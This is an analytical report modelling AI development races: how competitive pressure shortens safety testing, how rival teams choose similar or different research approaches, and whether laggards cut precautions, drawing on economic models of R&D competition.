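The models so far treat safety as something a team gives up for a better score. In practice, the choice often comes later, when a team with a working system must decide how long to test it, much as a scientist decides when to publish. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models two researchers who each improve a project for a while and then publish, with more credit going to the first. A researcher working alone stops when the percentage growth in the project's value falls to the rate at which they discount the future. With a competitor, the researcher stops earlier, because they also risk being scooped each extra week they wait.

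The worked extension here replaces the quality of a paper with the safety of an AI system. A team tests for a time *m* and reaches safety 1 − exp(−*m*), so one unit of time removes about 63% of the danger that remains. (This *m* is unrelated to decisiveness.) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also assumes that safety research brings diminishing returns of this kind. Meanwhile a rival may release its own system first, at a constant rate *h* per unit of time, in which case the team gets nothing. The chance that no rival has done so by time *m* is exp(−*hm*). The team therefore maximises

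(1 − exp(−*m*)) × exp(−*hm*).

It should stop when the percentage gain in safety from a moment's more testing equals the risk of pre-emption in that moment. Solving for that point gives a safety level of

*s* = 1/(1 + *h*).

| Rate of pre-emption (*h*) | Time spent testing | Safety reached | Chance of still being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 91% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 50% | 50% |

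Impatience has the same effect as the risk of pre-emption. If the team discounts the future at a rate *r*, the formula becomes 1/(1 + *r* + *h*), so even a team with no rivals chooses less than complete safety.

Hill and Stein's model gives a possible source for *h*. Suppose that a rival certainly exists, the loser gets no credit and neither side discounts the future. If each researcher believes the other began at most Δ units of time earlier or later, with every date in between equally likely, their formula implies that *h* = 1/Δ. This accounts for the rival's own decision about when to stop. Rivals who are at most ten units apart test to 91% safety, compared with 50% for rivals at most one unit apart. A shared approach shortens Δ to the extent that teams reach a working system at about the same time.

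Similarity between approaches also changes what a team learns from its own success. If each untried approach has a one-in-five chance of working, and a rival whose approach works would release its system at a rate of 0.5, then before anyone succeeds each rival seems to pose a risk of about 0.1 (one-fifth of 0.5), whichever approach it is following. Once one team gets its system to work, it knows that its approach is sound, so the risk from a rival on the same approach rises to 0.5. The risk from a rival on an independent approach stays at 0.1, because the team's success is not evidence that the other approach works. The team tests to 67% safety when its rival is on the same approach and 91% when its rival is on an independent one.

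The jump comes just when a laboratory has something to test. The laboratory may have sincerely planned a long period of testing when it thought its rivals would probably fail, but carrying out that plan now makes it much more likely to lose the race. All the laboratories on that approach are in the same position, since the breakthrough that makes testing necessary is also evidence that the others are probably close.

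When a team has several rivals, their rates add together. With three rivals on the same approach, *h* is 1.5 and the team tests to only 40% safety, compared with an *h* of 0.3 and 77% safety if the three are on separate approaches. Each independent rival adds less pressure, but five of them bring *h* to 0.5, the same as a single rival on the shared approach. A field with one team on each of many approaches could therefore be just as rushed as a field with two similar teams.

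Assuming a constant rate probably understates the advantage of independence. If a rival using another approach has released nothing after several months, its approach most likely doesn't work, so the risk of pre-emption shrinks as testing goes on. With the same one-in-five chance, a team that accounts for this tests for about 4.2 units of time instead of 2.4 and reaches 99% safety. The team can't draw the same conclusion about a rival that shares its approach, because it already knows that approach works.

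This protection lasts only while rivals stay on their original approaches. A team that announces its success reveals which approach works, and teams that can quickly switch to it become direct rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention this danger as one reason for states to hide their progress, since even showing that something is possible can attract more competition. A long testing period is easier to sustain if the breakthrough is secret or hard to copy.

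So far a disaster has cost the team only its prize. Suppose instead that any disaster, whoever causes it, is *D* times as bad as winning is good, and that both teams test equally carefully. The safety level becomes

*s* = (1 + *D*)/(1 + *D* + *h*).

With *h* = 1, a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good raises safety from 50% to 91%, so fear of catastrophe can offset much of the competitive pressure. This seems to conflict with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which a worse catastrophe doesn't delay deployment. There, the harm from a catastrophe enters both players' payoffs in the same way, so it cancels out when each compares going first with going second. Each player also expects the other to deploy if it waits, which resembles a very large *h* in the testing model, where safety approaches zero for any fixed *D*. The size of the catastrophe matters when a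 team has some time before its rivals arrive, and teams with similar approaches have less time.

### Knowing how rivals are doing

Engineers who use the same method can often judge a rival's position from its chips, its hiring and a few published test scores. They would have more trouble comparing a large language model with a program modelled on an animal brain. This difficulty seems to be an argument for a variety of approaches, because the race in the 2013 model is safest when teams have no information.

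But in that case a team doesn't even know its own capability. A team that understands its own system but can't assess its rival's has private information, which for two teams at *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 is as dangerous as public information. At these values, making rivals harder to assess therefore doesn't reduce the danger by itself. It helps only if the approach is so new that a team can't tell how capable its own system is, which becomes less plausible as its systems begin to work.

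Sharing an approach can also make secrecy about results less effective. If two teams' capabilities are perfectly correlated, a team that knows its own capability also knows its rival's, even if neither publishes anything. Both teams then know they are level, and the risk is 100%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. As in their draft, publishing capabilities makes less decisive races safer than secrecy does, but it can make highly decisive races more dangerous, because states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. For example, with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, publishing becomes more dangerous than secrecy at a decisiveness of 6.

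Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive when researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and more decisive when the technology is an improved version of an existing one. Races with many different approaches should therefore tend to be less decisive, and in such races hidden capabilities are more dangerous than public ones. Variety still has a large advantage in this model, because risk generally falls as a race becomes less decisive, whatever the teams know. But variety also makes rivals' capabilities harder to judge, which reduces that advantage somewhat rather than adding to it.

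Their main historical example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly how long the work would take. It spent far more on speeding up the work, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised the stakes of losing even if the physics had remained unclear.

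A stronger objection to relying on rivals that are hard to observe is that people may assume the worst about them. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without revealing the true numbers. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when American officials learned that the estimate was wrong, the United States had built 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that accurate information might have prevented the build-up. They also quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Both cases show governments or scientists acting on an exaggerated fear of a rival they couldn't observe. But neither shows directly that uncertainty about a rival led anyone to drop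 a particular precaution, and the missile case is mainly about how many weapons a country built.

In the testing model, such fear can eliminate the benefit of separate approaches. A team that correctly gives its rival's unfamiliar approach a one-in-five chance of working estimates *h* at 0.1 and tests to 91% safety. If it assumes that the approach will certainly work, its estimate rises to 0.5 and it stops at 67%, as it would if both teams used the same approach. A justified belief that its rival may fail keeps the team from rushing, but the team needs some understanding of the rival's work to form that belief.

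Secrecy can occasionally keep a race from starting. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret during the 1970s and 1980s, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the programme provoked no race with its rivals, who didn't know how far it had got. The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in 1957 was public, and the United States, which was only four months behind, hurried to respond. These cases suggest that ignorance is safest when rivals don't know there is anything to compete with. AI laboratories already know they are racing, so the satellite launch is the closer parallel.

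Poor visibility is also a problem for teams that would like to slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that agree to advance no faster than safety research, when each can see only the models its rival has released. The longer a firm can delay releasing a new model, the larger the lead it can build before the other notices and responds. If the danger of disaster is low, the firms race however short the delay. If it is high enough, they can keep to the slower pace even with long delays. In between, they can do so only if the delay is below a critical length. A firm is more likely to notice that a rival has sped up if it knows how the rival's method normally progresses. Variety in approaches, which makes a race less close, may therefore also make a slowdown harder to verify.

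More visibility does not always help a pause, however. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that when firms only partly trust one another, faster news of a rival's decision can at first make a pause harder to achieve. Each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first, and an equilibrium in which both stop at once can disappear. It returns when detection becomes fast enough that a firm can stop and expect its rival to notice and follow almost immediately.

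## Whether competing teams choose the same approach or different ones

So far this report has treated the similarity between teams' approaches as fixed, but in a real race teams choose their approaches. Economists who modelled this choice for ordinary research mostly concluded that competitors choose approaches that are too similar. This result depends on what a team earns when its rival also succeeds, and some models lead to the opposite conclusion.

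### Two teams and two approaches

Suppose a goal can be reached by two approaches. Approach A works with probability 0.5 and approach B with a lower probability, *b*. Teams on the same approach succeed or fail together, while the results of different approaches are independent. The prize is worth 1, and if both teams succeed they split it, which can also mean that each has an even chance of finishing first. (This example is a worked extension, a stripped-down relative of the published models below.)

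If both teams choose A, each expects 0.25. A team that moves to B takes the whole prize if B works and A fails, and half of it if both work, so it expects 0.75*b*. Moving therefore raises its expected share only if *b* exceeds 1/3.

Society needs only one success, so a second team on A adds nothing. With one team on each approach, the chance of at least one success is 0.5 + 0.5*b*, which is an improvement for any *b* above zero. At *b* = 0.3, it would rise from 50% to 65%. But the expected prize of the team that moved would fall from 0.25 to 0.225, so both stay on A. The other team's expected prize would have risen by 0.175, because it would have had A to itself.

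Improving approach B does not guarantee that the teams will choose different approaches. Each team would rather stay on A and have the other switch, and if they can't agree on who switches, they may both choose the same approach. At *b* = 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which each team chooses A with probability 80%. The teams then choose the same approach 68% of the time, and the chance of success is 56%, compared with 70% if they had chosen different ones.

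When *n* teams use A, one of them gains by leaving it if *b* exceeds 1/(*n* + 1), so when more teams compete, they will try less promising approaches. The table shows how the teams divide at *b* = 0.3 when all successful teams share the prize equally.

| Teams | On approach A | On approach B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 65% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 65% |
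| 6 | 4 | 2 | 65% |

The third team is the first to use the second approach. The next three teams do not raise the chance of success, and at least two teams always use approach A.

### Why rivals' projects come out too similar

Dasgupta and Maskin analysed a fuller version of this choice. They began with what the sociologist Robert Merton called "multiples", cases in which several researchers independently make the same discovery. Multiples alone do not prove waste, because when nobody knows what will work, society should want several attempts, and sometimes more than one will succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin asked whether competition produces more multiples than is best for society.

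In their model, two firms each pick a project on a line from 0 to 1, one firm from each half. The closer together the projects are, the more strongly the quality of their results is correlated. The midpoint is the conventional choice, and projects further from it cost more because unusual research needs more resources. Society uses only the better of the two results, and the firm that produced it receives its full value.

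The two firms' earnings therefore add up to exactly what society gains, so a firm's interest can differ from society's only because the firm ignores how its choice affects its rival. When a firm chooses an approach less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to do well when the firm does badly. Society benefits because it can use the good result, but the firm pays for the unusual research and the rival gets the prize. As a result, each firm chooses an approach too similar to the other's. In the two-approach example, the benefit that a firm ignores is the 0.175 that the remaining team would have gained.

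Dasgupta and Maskin prove the result twice, under different assumptions. Their Proposition 2 covers projects whose outcomes vary continuously in quality. It requires that moving two projects closer together does most to raise the probability of equal outcomes, and does less to raise the probability of unequal outcomes the further apart they are. Good and bad luck must also be symmetric, and the firms must care only about their average earnings, not about risk.

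Proposition 3 covers projects that simply succeed or fail, and it allows for firms that dislike risk and a winner who receives less than society gains. All projects cost the same, but unusual ones are less likely to work, and none has a better than even chance. The proof also assumes that succeeding alone is worth more than twice as much to a firm as sharing success. In both cases the firms are evenly matched and their number is fixed. Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative. Without strong enough assumptions about costs, it shows only which small changes to the market outcome would be improvements.

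Excessive similarity is therefore a market failure. Even if both firms know the whole range of projects and neither imitates the other, they can still choose projects that are too similar, because neither is paid for being a backup in case the other fails.

This result, however, depends on there being some disadvantage to choosing a different approach. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that if a firm could reduce correlation without giving anything up, it would do so, and society would want the same. In the example, a team gains by leaving A for an equally good approach, since its expected prize rises from 0.25 to 0.375. For comparison, they cite Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986), which also studies firms competing for a winner-take-all patent. In that model, neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation in itself. Firms and society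 may still disagree about technical risk, depending on how skewed the distribution of discovery dates is and how much they dislike risk.

The disagreement between the two papers is therefore smaller than it looks. Whether AI developers choose the same approach too often depends on whether the unfamiliar approaches are more expensive or less promising than the familiar one. If they are, Dasgupta and Maskin's argument applies. If several approaches look equally good and cost about the same, there is little reason to expect rivals to choose the same one, apart from the difficulty of coordinating.

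### Too much technical risk

In the earlier example of excessive technical risk, the first firm's project has a quality between 4 and 5, and its rival can choose either the same range or a range of 3 to 6. If the winner earns the quality of its result, the wider range raises the rival's expected earnings from 2.33 to 2.61 and lowers the first firm's from 2.33 to 2.28. Society gains 0.22 because the better of the two results improves on average, but the rival gains 0.28. If the project with the wider range cost an extra 0.25, the rival would still choose it, even though society would be worse off.

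Dasgupta and Maskin generalise this in Proposition 5. They assume that the firms' results are independent, that a riskier project has the same average quality as a safer one, and that very good results are reasonably likely. Formally, the last condition is that quality multiplied by its probability density rises with quality, which rules out projects whose probability density falls steeply towards the top of the range.

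Proposition 5 does not contradict the finding of too much similarity, because it holds correlation fixed at zero and varies only the spread. But the two distortions should have opposite effects on safety. Speculative research by separate teams adds independent luck and so weakens the incentive to cut safety, unless they all gamble on the same idea. (This is an inference.)

### More firms and fiercer competition

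Dasgupta and Maskin's model always has two firms, each with one project. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) allows any number of firms, and each can pursue as many approaches as it likes. Exactly one approach works. All are equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to try. Every firm that invested in the right approach gets the innovation, and firms without it can no longer compete.

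Each firm would like to stick to the cheap approaches, but so would its rivals, and success is worth less when it is shared. Suppose an approach has a 1% chance of being right. The innovation is worth $900 million to a firm that alone has it, $300 million each to two firms and $100 million each to three. The expected gain from trying the approach is then $9 million, $3 million or $1 million. With three firms in the market, all three try any approach that costs less than $1 million. Two try those that cost between $1 million and $3 million, one tries those between $3 million and $9 million, and nobody tries anything dearer. (The figures are illustrative, but Letina proves that the equilibrium has this staircase shape.)

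Letina finds that adding firms does not reduce the variety of approaches or the amount of duplication, and may increase either or both. In the illustration, a fourth firm might only add another copy of the cheapest approaches. The table for two approaches follows the same pattern, with the third team adding variety and the fourth adding only duplication.

Fiercer competition among a given number of firms has a different effect: it raises variety but lowers duplication. Letina defines fiercer competition as any outside change that reduces firms' profits. If two firms that both had the innovation earned only $100 million each, instead of $300 million, they would both pursue the same approach only if it cost less than $1 million. Their profits from the old technology would also shrink. Being the only innovator would then be more valuable, so some approaches that used to be too expensive would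 become worth trying. In the two-approach example, if two successful teams earned only 0.2 each instead of 0.5, a team would leave A whenever *b* exceeded one-sixth.

"More competition" is therefore an ambiguous recommendation. A race with many developers and comfortable profits for all could have considerable variety and still have many developers on the favourite approach. A race with few developers, in which a second success is worth almost nothing, would push them towards different approaches. But when almost the whole prize goes to the winner, losing is also much worse, and the size of the winner's share affects safety directly as well as through the choice of approach.

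Letina shows that in a large class of markets where firms sell identical products, they always invest in too little variety. Duplication has some benefit in this model, because two firms with the same innovation compete on price. Letina connects the model to the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. The merger would have cut the Department of Defense's suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. Because the government already paid for most of the firms' research, its main worry was losing a distinct approach rather than research funding.

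*If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) reaches a conclusion that seems to favour large firms. Its model holds the total number of experiments constant and varies who runs them. According to *The Case for Betting on Long Shots*, a summary from the authors' business school, Duke Fuqua, firms that can each run only one experiment tend to crowd around the same "safe" approach, which makes them more likely to all fail together. Similarly, in the two-approach example, a single organisation that owned both teams would put one on each approach at *b* = 0.3, because it would keep the whole prize whichever approach worked.

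The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how many approaches a firm can try. Letina's firms can fund any approach they expect to be profitable, so a merger removes a competitor without making it possible to try anything new. In Arora and colleagues' model, each small firm has one attempt, and combining the firms' attempts lets one decision-maker spread them across different approaches. Which model is the better guide to an AI race depends on whether a laboratory can make several serious attempts at once. If training one leading system takes most of its computing power, the laboratory can make only one, like the small firms in Arora and colleagues' model.

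Rivals can also coordinate without merging. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, extend the 2016 model to two firms with limited budgets that may share their research and its results. When competition between the firms is weak or borrowing is expensive, dropping duplicate projects can free enough money to try approaches that neither would have tried alone. When competition is strong and money is easy to raise, the firms keep the savings and try fewer approaches than they would separately, because sharing results prevents either from getting ahead of the other.

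### Crowding into the most valuable problems

The same pressure affects which problem researchers work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, consider a fixed number of researchers who choose among open problems of different value. Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. A researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability *p*, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability *q*, which is between *p* and 2*p*.

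Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.75. Adding the second researcher to the more valuable problem raises the chance of solving it by 25 percentage points, while putting that researcher on the other problem raises its chance by 50 points. Society should therefore put both on the valuable problem only if it is worth at least twice as much as the other. But two researchers who share the reward each expect 37.5% of the valuable problem's worth, so both choose it once it is worth a third more than the other. When it is worth between a third more and twice as much, both work on it even though society would be better served if they split up. This happens because a newcomer earns the average return on a problem but adds only the marginal return, and the difference reduces the other researcher's expected reward.

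The losses grow over time. When one researcher solves a problem, the others working on it have to switch to something else, which uses up resources. A valuable problem would also keep its value if it were left open a little longer, but competitors have no reason to wait, so they solve the best problems too soon. Hopenhayn and Squintani stress that they are studying the choice between problems. They leave the choice between approaches to the same problem to Dasgupta and Maskin, Letina and others. Their model is evidence that AI developers may all pursue the same lucrative capability, but it doesn't establish that they will use the same method.

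It also shows that crowding does no harm if a second researcher doubles the chance of success, because average and marginal returns are then equal and private choices match what is best for society. *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004) models two firms that repeatedly choose which of two projects to work on, each seeing the other's past choices. The outcome is efficient if the projects differ only in how likely they are to be the right one. If they also differ in other ways, such as cost, there may be too much duplication or too little. The opening example's assumption that a second team on approach A is completely wasted is therefore extreme, and it is least plausible when progress depends on many separate attempts and small discoveries within one approach.

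### When firms spread out too much

The strongest counterexample is in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002), which considers two research paths to the same improvement. Each path is a patent race that only one firm can win, and a patent on one path doesn't stop anyone from using the other. A firm that expects to win on the first path then has a strong reason to win on the second as well, because that would shut its rival out.

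Suppose a firm with the only improved technology earns 10, while two firms that both have it earn 3 each. A firm that already holds one patent then gains 7 by taking the other before a rival does, although a second way to get the same improvement has no value to society. Farrell and colleagues find that this can lead firms to split their effort between paths even when concentrating on one would be more efficient. They call this pre-emption, meaning that a firm blocks its rival's route rather than just reaching the goal first.

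The incentive to block rivals depends on the first firm to succeed on a path being able to exclude others from it. If firms instead protect their research through secrecy, as in another of Farrell and colleagues' models, rivals can still use whatever they discover themselves, so the incentive disappears. Large AI developers could still try to exclude one another by buying up scarce inputs. Farrell and colleagues note that a firm may expand its work on a path partly to make research more expensive for competitors.

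Even where pre-emption does produce more variety, it may not produce more varied teams. In the patent model both firms can end up working on both paths. There would be two approaches in the field, but each firm would have nearly the same collection of projects, so their overall progress could remain close. For safety, an extra approach inside every laboratory is a poor substitute for laboratories that differ from one another. (This too is an inference.)

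Farrell and colleagues also discuss an earlier result by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in which the total number of projects does not depend on the number of firms. The result assumes that price competition is so fierce that a second success wipes out all profit, so a project is profitable only when every other project fails, whoever owns it. Such firms would also want their results to be negatively correlated with their rivals', the opposite of crowding. Farrell and colleagues show that the result does not hold when competition is less intense. In one of their examples, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the number of projects is highest with four firms and falls when more enter.

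### Shared information and shared targets

Teams may also choose the same approach because they have the same information. Nakajima (2026), in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, imagines sixteen boxes, one of which holds a prize, and eight searchers who can open one box each. Each searcher receives a clue that points to the right box 20% of the time. If they all follow their own clues, the group finds the prize 83% of the time. If they pool their clues and all open the box that looks best, each searcher is more likely to be right, but the group finds the prize only 38% of the time because it tries only one box. Even without clues, eight searchers sent to eight different boxes would find the prize half the time.

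Nakajima then lets the searchers choose for themselves after pooling their clues, and those who find the prize split it. They spread out somewhat to avoid sharing, and find the prize 60% of the time. But without a way to coordinate, they open fewer than three different boxes on average. A coordinator with the same information would find the prize 86% of the time. If the prize went only to a searcher who found it alone, the searchers would spread out fully in every equilibrium where no one chooses at random. That rule is an extreme version of the fierce competition in Letina's model.

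Private clues also lose their advantage when they come from the same source. In Nakajima's model, once searchers copy a common clue about 79% of the time, they do worse by following their own clues than by competing with pooled information. Similarly, AI researchers who read the same papers and move between the same employers may not form independent judgments about what will work.

A success spreads information too. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor, which estimates that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible. Firms may respond by hiding their progress. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that divide their effort between developing a product directly and looking for a new technology that would speed up the work. When the reward for winning is too large, firms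 that find the new technology may keep it secret, which slows innovation overall. Secrecy may keep teams on different approaches for longer, but in this model that happens because some teams are left with the slower one.

Developers who compete on the same tests can still build different systems. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers who divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding to beat one another in head-to-head comparisons. Developers with the same production methods can settle on the same mix of capabilities. In one example, two developers are each four times as productive as the other in a different capability, and each invests only in the capability where it is stronger. In another, two developers with very different methods end up with almost identical mixes because both put everything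 into the capability that counts most in the comparison.

Different approaches can lead to similar products. A developer can also have distinct strengths without having a wide lead. Raman and colleagues examined data from LM Arena, a site where people compare language models' answers, and from the model marketplace OpenRouter. They found that developers kept their particular strengths while the competition at the top became more crowded.

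### Crowding and safety cuts

None of these models of research choice includes a hazard, so their implications for AI safety are inferences. If evenly matched teams crowd onto one approach, they create the kind of close race in which teams gain the most from cutting safety. This market failure would then reduce the chance that anyone succeeds and also make the winner's system more dangerous.

The testing model from the previous section shows how large the second cost could be. Let approach B work with probability 0.2, and keep the earlier release rate of 0.5 for a rival whose approach works. Both teams choose A. If A works, each tests its system to only 67% safety, so the overall chance of disaster is about 17%. If one team had chosen B instead, a successful team on A would have tested to 91% safety. A successful team on B would have tested to 80%, because its rival would have had the more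 promising approach. The overall chance of disaster would have been about 7%, even though the chance of a working system would have risen from 50% to 60%. (This is a worked extension.)

A team that foresaw the rush would have another reason to leave A, since winning is worth less if the winning system is likely to fail. This lowers the value of *b* at which a team leaves A from one-third to a little over a quarter, but not enough to separate the teams in this example. Each team also still ignores that moving would give its rival time to test.

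Choosing different approaches would not stop teams from rushing either. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) models a patent race in which firms can choose any probability distribution over breakthrough dates, with more ambitious distributions costing more. The firms' results are independent, so there is none of the crowding that Dasgupta and Maskin describe. Breakthroughs still come earlier than a planner would want, because each firm is racing for the whole prize, while the planner values only how much sooner the breakthrough comes than it would have from a rival.

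The inference is also weaker for unequal rivals, since a team that is behind may choose an unusual approach because it can't win with the common one. But when the teams are equal, the race is close partly because they choose similar approaches. A regulator who assumed that the technology dictated this similarity would overlook that a different reward could change the teams' choices.

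## Leaders, laggards and the choice between an unusual approach and a safety cut

A team that is already ahead would like both teams to use the same approach, which protects its lead, while the laggard would like to use a different one, which might erase that lead. A laggard with an unusual approach to try therefore has a way to catch up without dropping precautions, although it could still drop them as well.

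### Why a laggard wants to be different

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms climbing a quality ladder. In each period, both firms simultaneously choose between two research paths, each with some chance of raising a firm one step. Budgets are fixed, so the firms choose only their paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, while results on different paths are independent. Each firm's earnings depend only on the quality gap between them, and their combined earnings are constant.

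If the firms follow the same path, the gap between them stays the same. If they take different paths and each path works half the time, the gap grows in a quarter of periods and shrinks in another quarter, so its expected size doesn't change.

A leader that is far enough ahead does not want this bet. It already earns about as much as it ever can, so Cabral finds that it would lose more if its rival came closer than it would gain from a longer lead. The laggard is in the opposite position. To extend this with an illustration, suppose the leader's chance of winning the whole race is 70% with a lead of one step, 85% with two and 92% with three. A leader two steps ahead would gain 7 percentage points from one more step and lose 15 if its lead shrank by one. The laggard would gain 15 points by closing the gap by one step and lose 7 by falling another step behind.

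The laggard will even accept a worse approach in order to be different. Suppose approach A works 50% of the time and approach B only 40%. If the leader uses A and the laggard uses B, the gap shrinks 20% of the time and grows 30% of the time. On average the laggard falls further behind, but its chance of winning still rises from 15% to 15.9%. With these figures, B is worth trying if it works more than about 32% of the time.

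A leader that could predict this move would switch to B as well. Cabral compares this to the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so being predictable is a disadvantage for either player. If the two approaches are equally good, each firm chooses each approach half the time. In a single round of the example, with B at 40%, the leader chooses A 77.5% of the time and the laggard chooses it 22.5% of the time. They choose different approaches about 65% of the time.

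Because the laggard more often takes the worse approach, the leader tends to pull further ahead, even though it spends no more on research than its rival. Cabral proves this for approaches that are almost equally promising. When one approach is much better, both firms use it, and the laggard gives up the advantage of being different.

The model also assumes that neither firm sees the other's choice before making its own. Cabral conjectures that a leader that saw the laggard's choice first would pull away faster, and that a laggard that saw the leader's choice first would offset some of its disadvantage. Firms on the same path need not succeed or fail together every time, but their results must be equally correlated whichever path they share. If the correlation were stronger on the worse path, the laggard might catch up instead.

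The restriction to two firms is especially important, as Cabral illustrates with sailing. When only two boats race, the leader can protect its lead by covering the other, which keeps their fortunes closely linked. With more boats the best tactics are much more complicated, and Cabral suspects that research races are similar. An AI laboratory with three rivals on three different approaches could not match them all unless it had the resources for several serious projects. More laggards might therefore make it harder for a leader to suppress variety, but the model does not establish this.

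### Gambling on technical risk

A laggard can also gamble by choosing research with a less predictable outcome. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one, where "safe" and "risky" refer to technical risk, not hazard. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reaches a similar result for a two-stage race. The firm behind is more likely to choose the riskier of two innovation paths that require the same effort on average, while the leader invests more.

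Suppose a laggard expects to finish three months after the leader. If that date can vary by only a month either way, it cannot win. If it switches to research with the same average finishing date but a range of six months either way, it wins a quarter of the time. It will probably finish very late, but if only the winner gets anything, losing by nine months is no worse than losing by three.

Experiments with ordinary contests partly support this. According to the review in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the contest is closer to winner-take-all, but the results depend on the rules and on participants' earlier wins and losses.

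*Go For Broke or Play it Safe* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models two players who continually choose how variable their progress is, without changing its average. Patient players play it safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, and one soon becomes dominant. By the reasoning in the previous section, such risk-taking would also weaken the incentive to cut safety in an AI race, unless both teams bet on the same idea.

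### When a laggard becomes dangerous

Unlike these models of leaders and laggards, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, includes a hazard. In its model, the danger of an uneven race depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. A simpler worked extension shows why both matter.

Suppose the leader is waiting until its system is safe. If the laggard also waits, the leader wins. If the laggard deploys an immature system at once, it wins with probability *k* and causes a disaster with probability *r*. Otherwise the leader wins as before. As in the 2013 race model, the laggard values its own success at 1, its rival's at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. It gains from deploying early if

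*ke* > *r*(1 − *e*).

The left side is the benefit of sometimes taking the victory from the leader, and the right side is the cost of sometimes turning the leader's victory into a disaster. For a very hostile laggard, this cost is small because it puts little value on the leader's victory.

In the table, a laggard that deploys early runs a 10% risk of disaster. Its chance of winning by deploying early is 2% if it is weak and 30% if it is capable. A team that has caught up also has a 30% chance of winning by deploying early, but its risk of disaster is only 3% because it understands the technology better. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of winning later with a safe system.

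| Enmity (*e*) | Risk from a weak laggard | Risk from a capable laggard | Risk from a team that has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 10% | 3% |

At an enmity of 0.2, a close race is more dangerous because a team that has caught up deploys early, while a laggard waits. At 0.5 and above, a capable laggard creates more danger than it would if it were level, since two level teams would have a combined risk of only about 6% even if both deployed early. A weak laggard never finds the gamble worthwhile at these levels of enmity. The most dangerous competitor is therefore a hostile one that has a real chance of winning but has to take risks to do it.

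Making the technology safer does not always help. At an enmity of 0.2, the capable laggard waits if early deployment carries a 10% risk. If research lowers that risk to 7%, the laggard deploys, and the danger rises from zero to 7%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this risk compensation. When competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even harm.

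### The argument that an unusual approach relieves the pressure

The laggard in this example can only wait or risk other people's safety. A second approach might be a better gamble. If it fails, the laggard loses years of work but harms nobody, and if it succeeds, the laggard can win with a properly tested system. By this argument, a variety of approaches should make laggards less dangerous.

In a worked extension of the argument, the leader will finish on a known date with a safe system, and the laggard expects to finish some months later. With the familiar approach, the laggard may finish up to 1.5 months before or after its expected date, and with the unusual approach, up to six months before or after. In both cases, every date in the range is equally likely. Dropping a test saves one month but lowers the chance that the finished system works from 100% to 70%. The laggard is fully hostile,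 so it cares only about its chance of winning with a system that works.

A laggard one month behind has a 17% chance of finishing first with a working system if it uses the familiar approach and takes every precaution. Dropping the test raises its chance of finishing first to 50%, but its chance of doing so with a working system rises only to 35%. If it uses the unusual approach, its chance of finishing first with a working system is 42% with full testing and 35% without the test, so it chooses the unusual approach and tests fully. The table repeats the comparison for longer delays.

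| Months behind | Best choice if only the familiar approach exists | Chance the laggard causes a disaster | Best choice if both approaches exist | Chance the laggard causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop the test | 15% | Unusual approach, full testing | 0% |
| 2 | Drop the test | 5% | Unusual approach, full testing | 0% |
| 3 | Cannot win | 0% | Unusual approach, full testing | 0% |
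| 4 | Cannot win | 0% | Unusual approach, drop the test | 7.5% |
| 5 | Cannot win | 0% | Unusual approach, drop the test | 5% |

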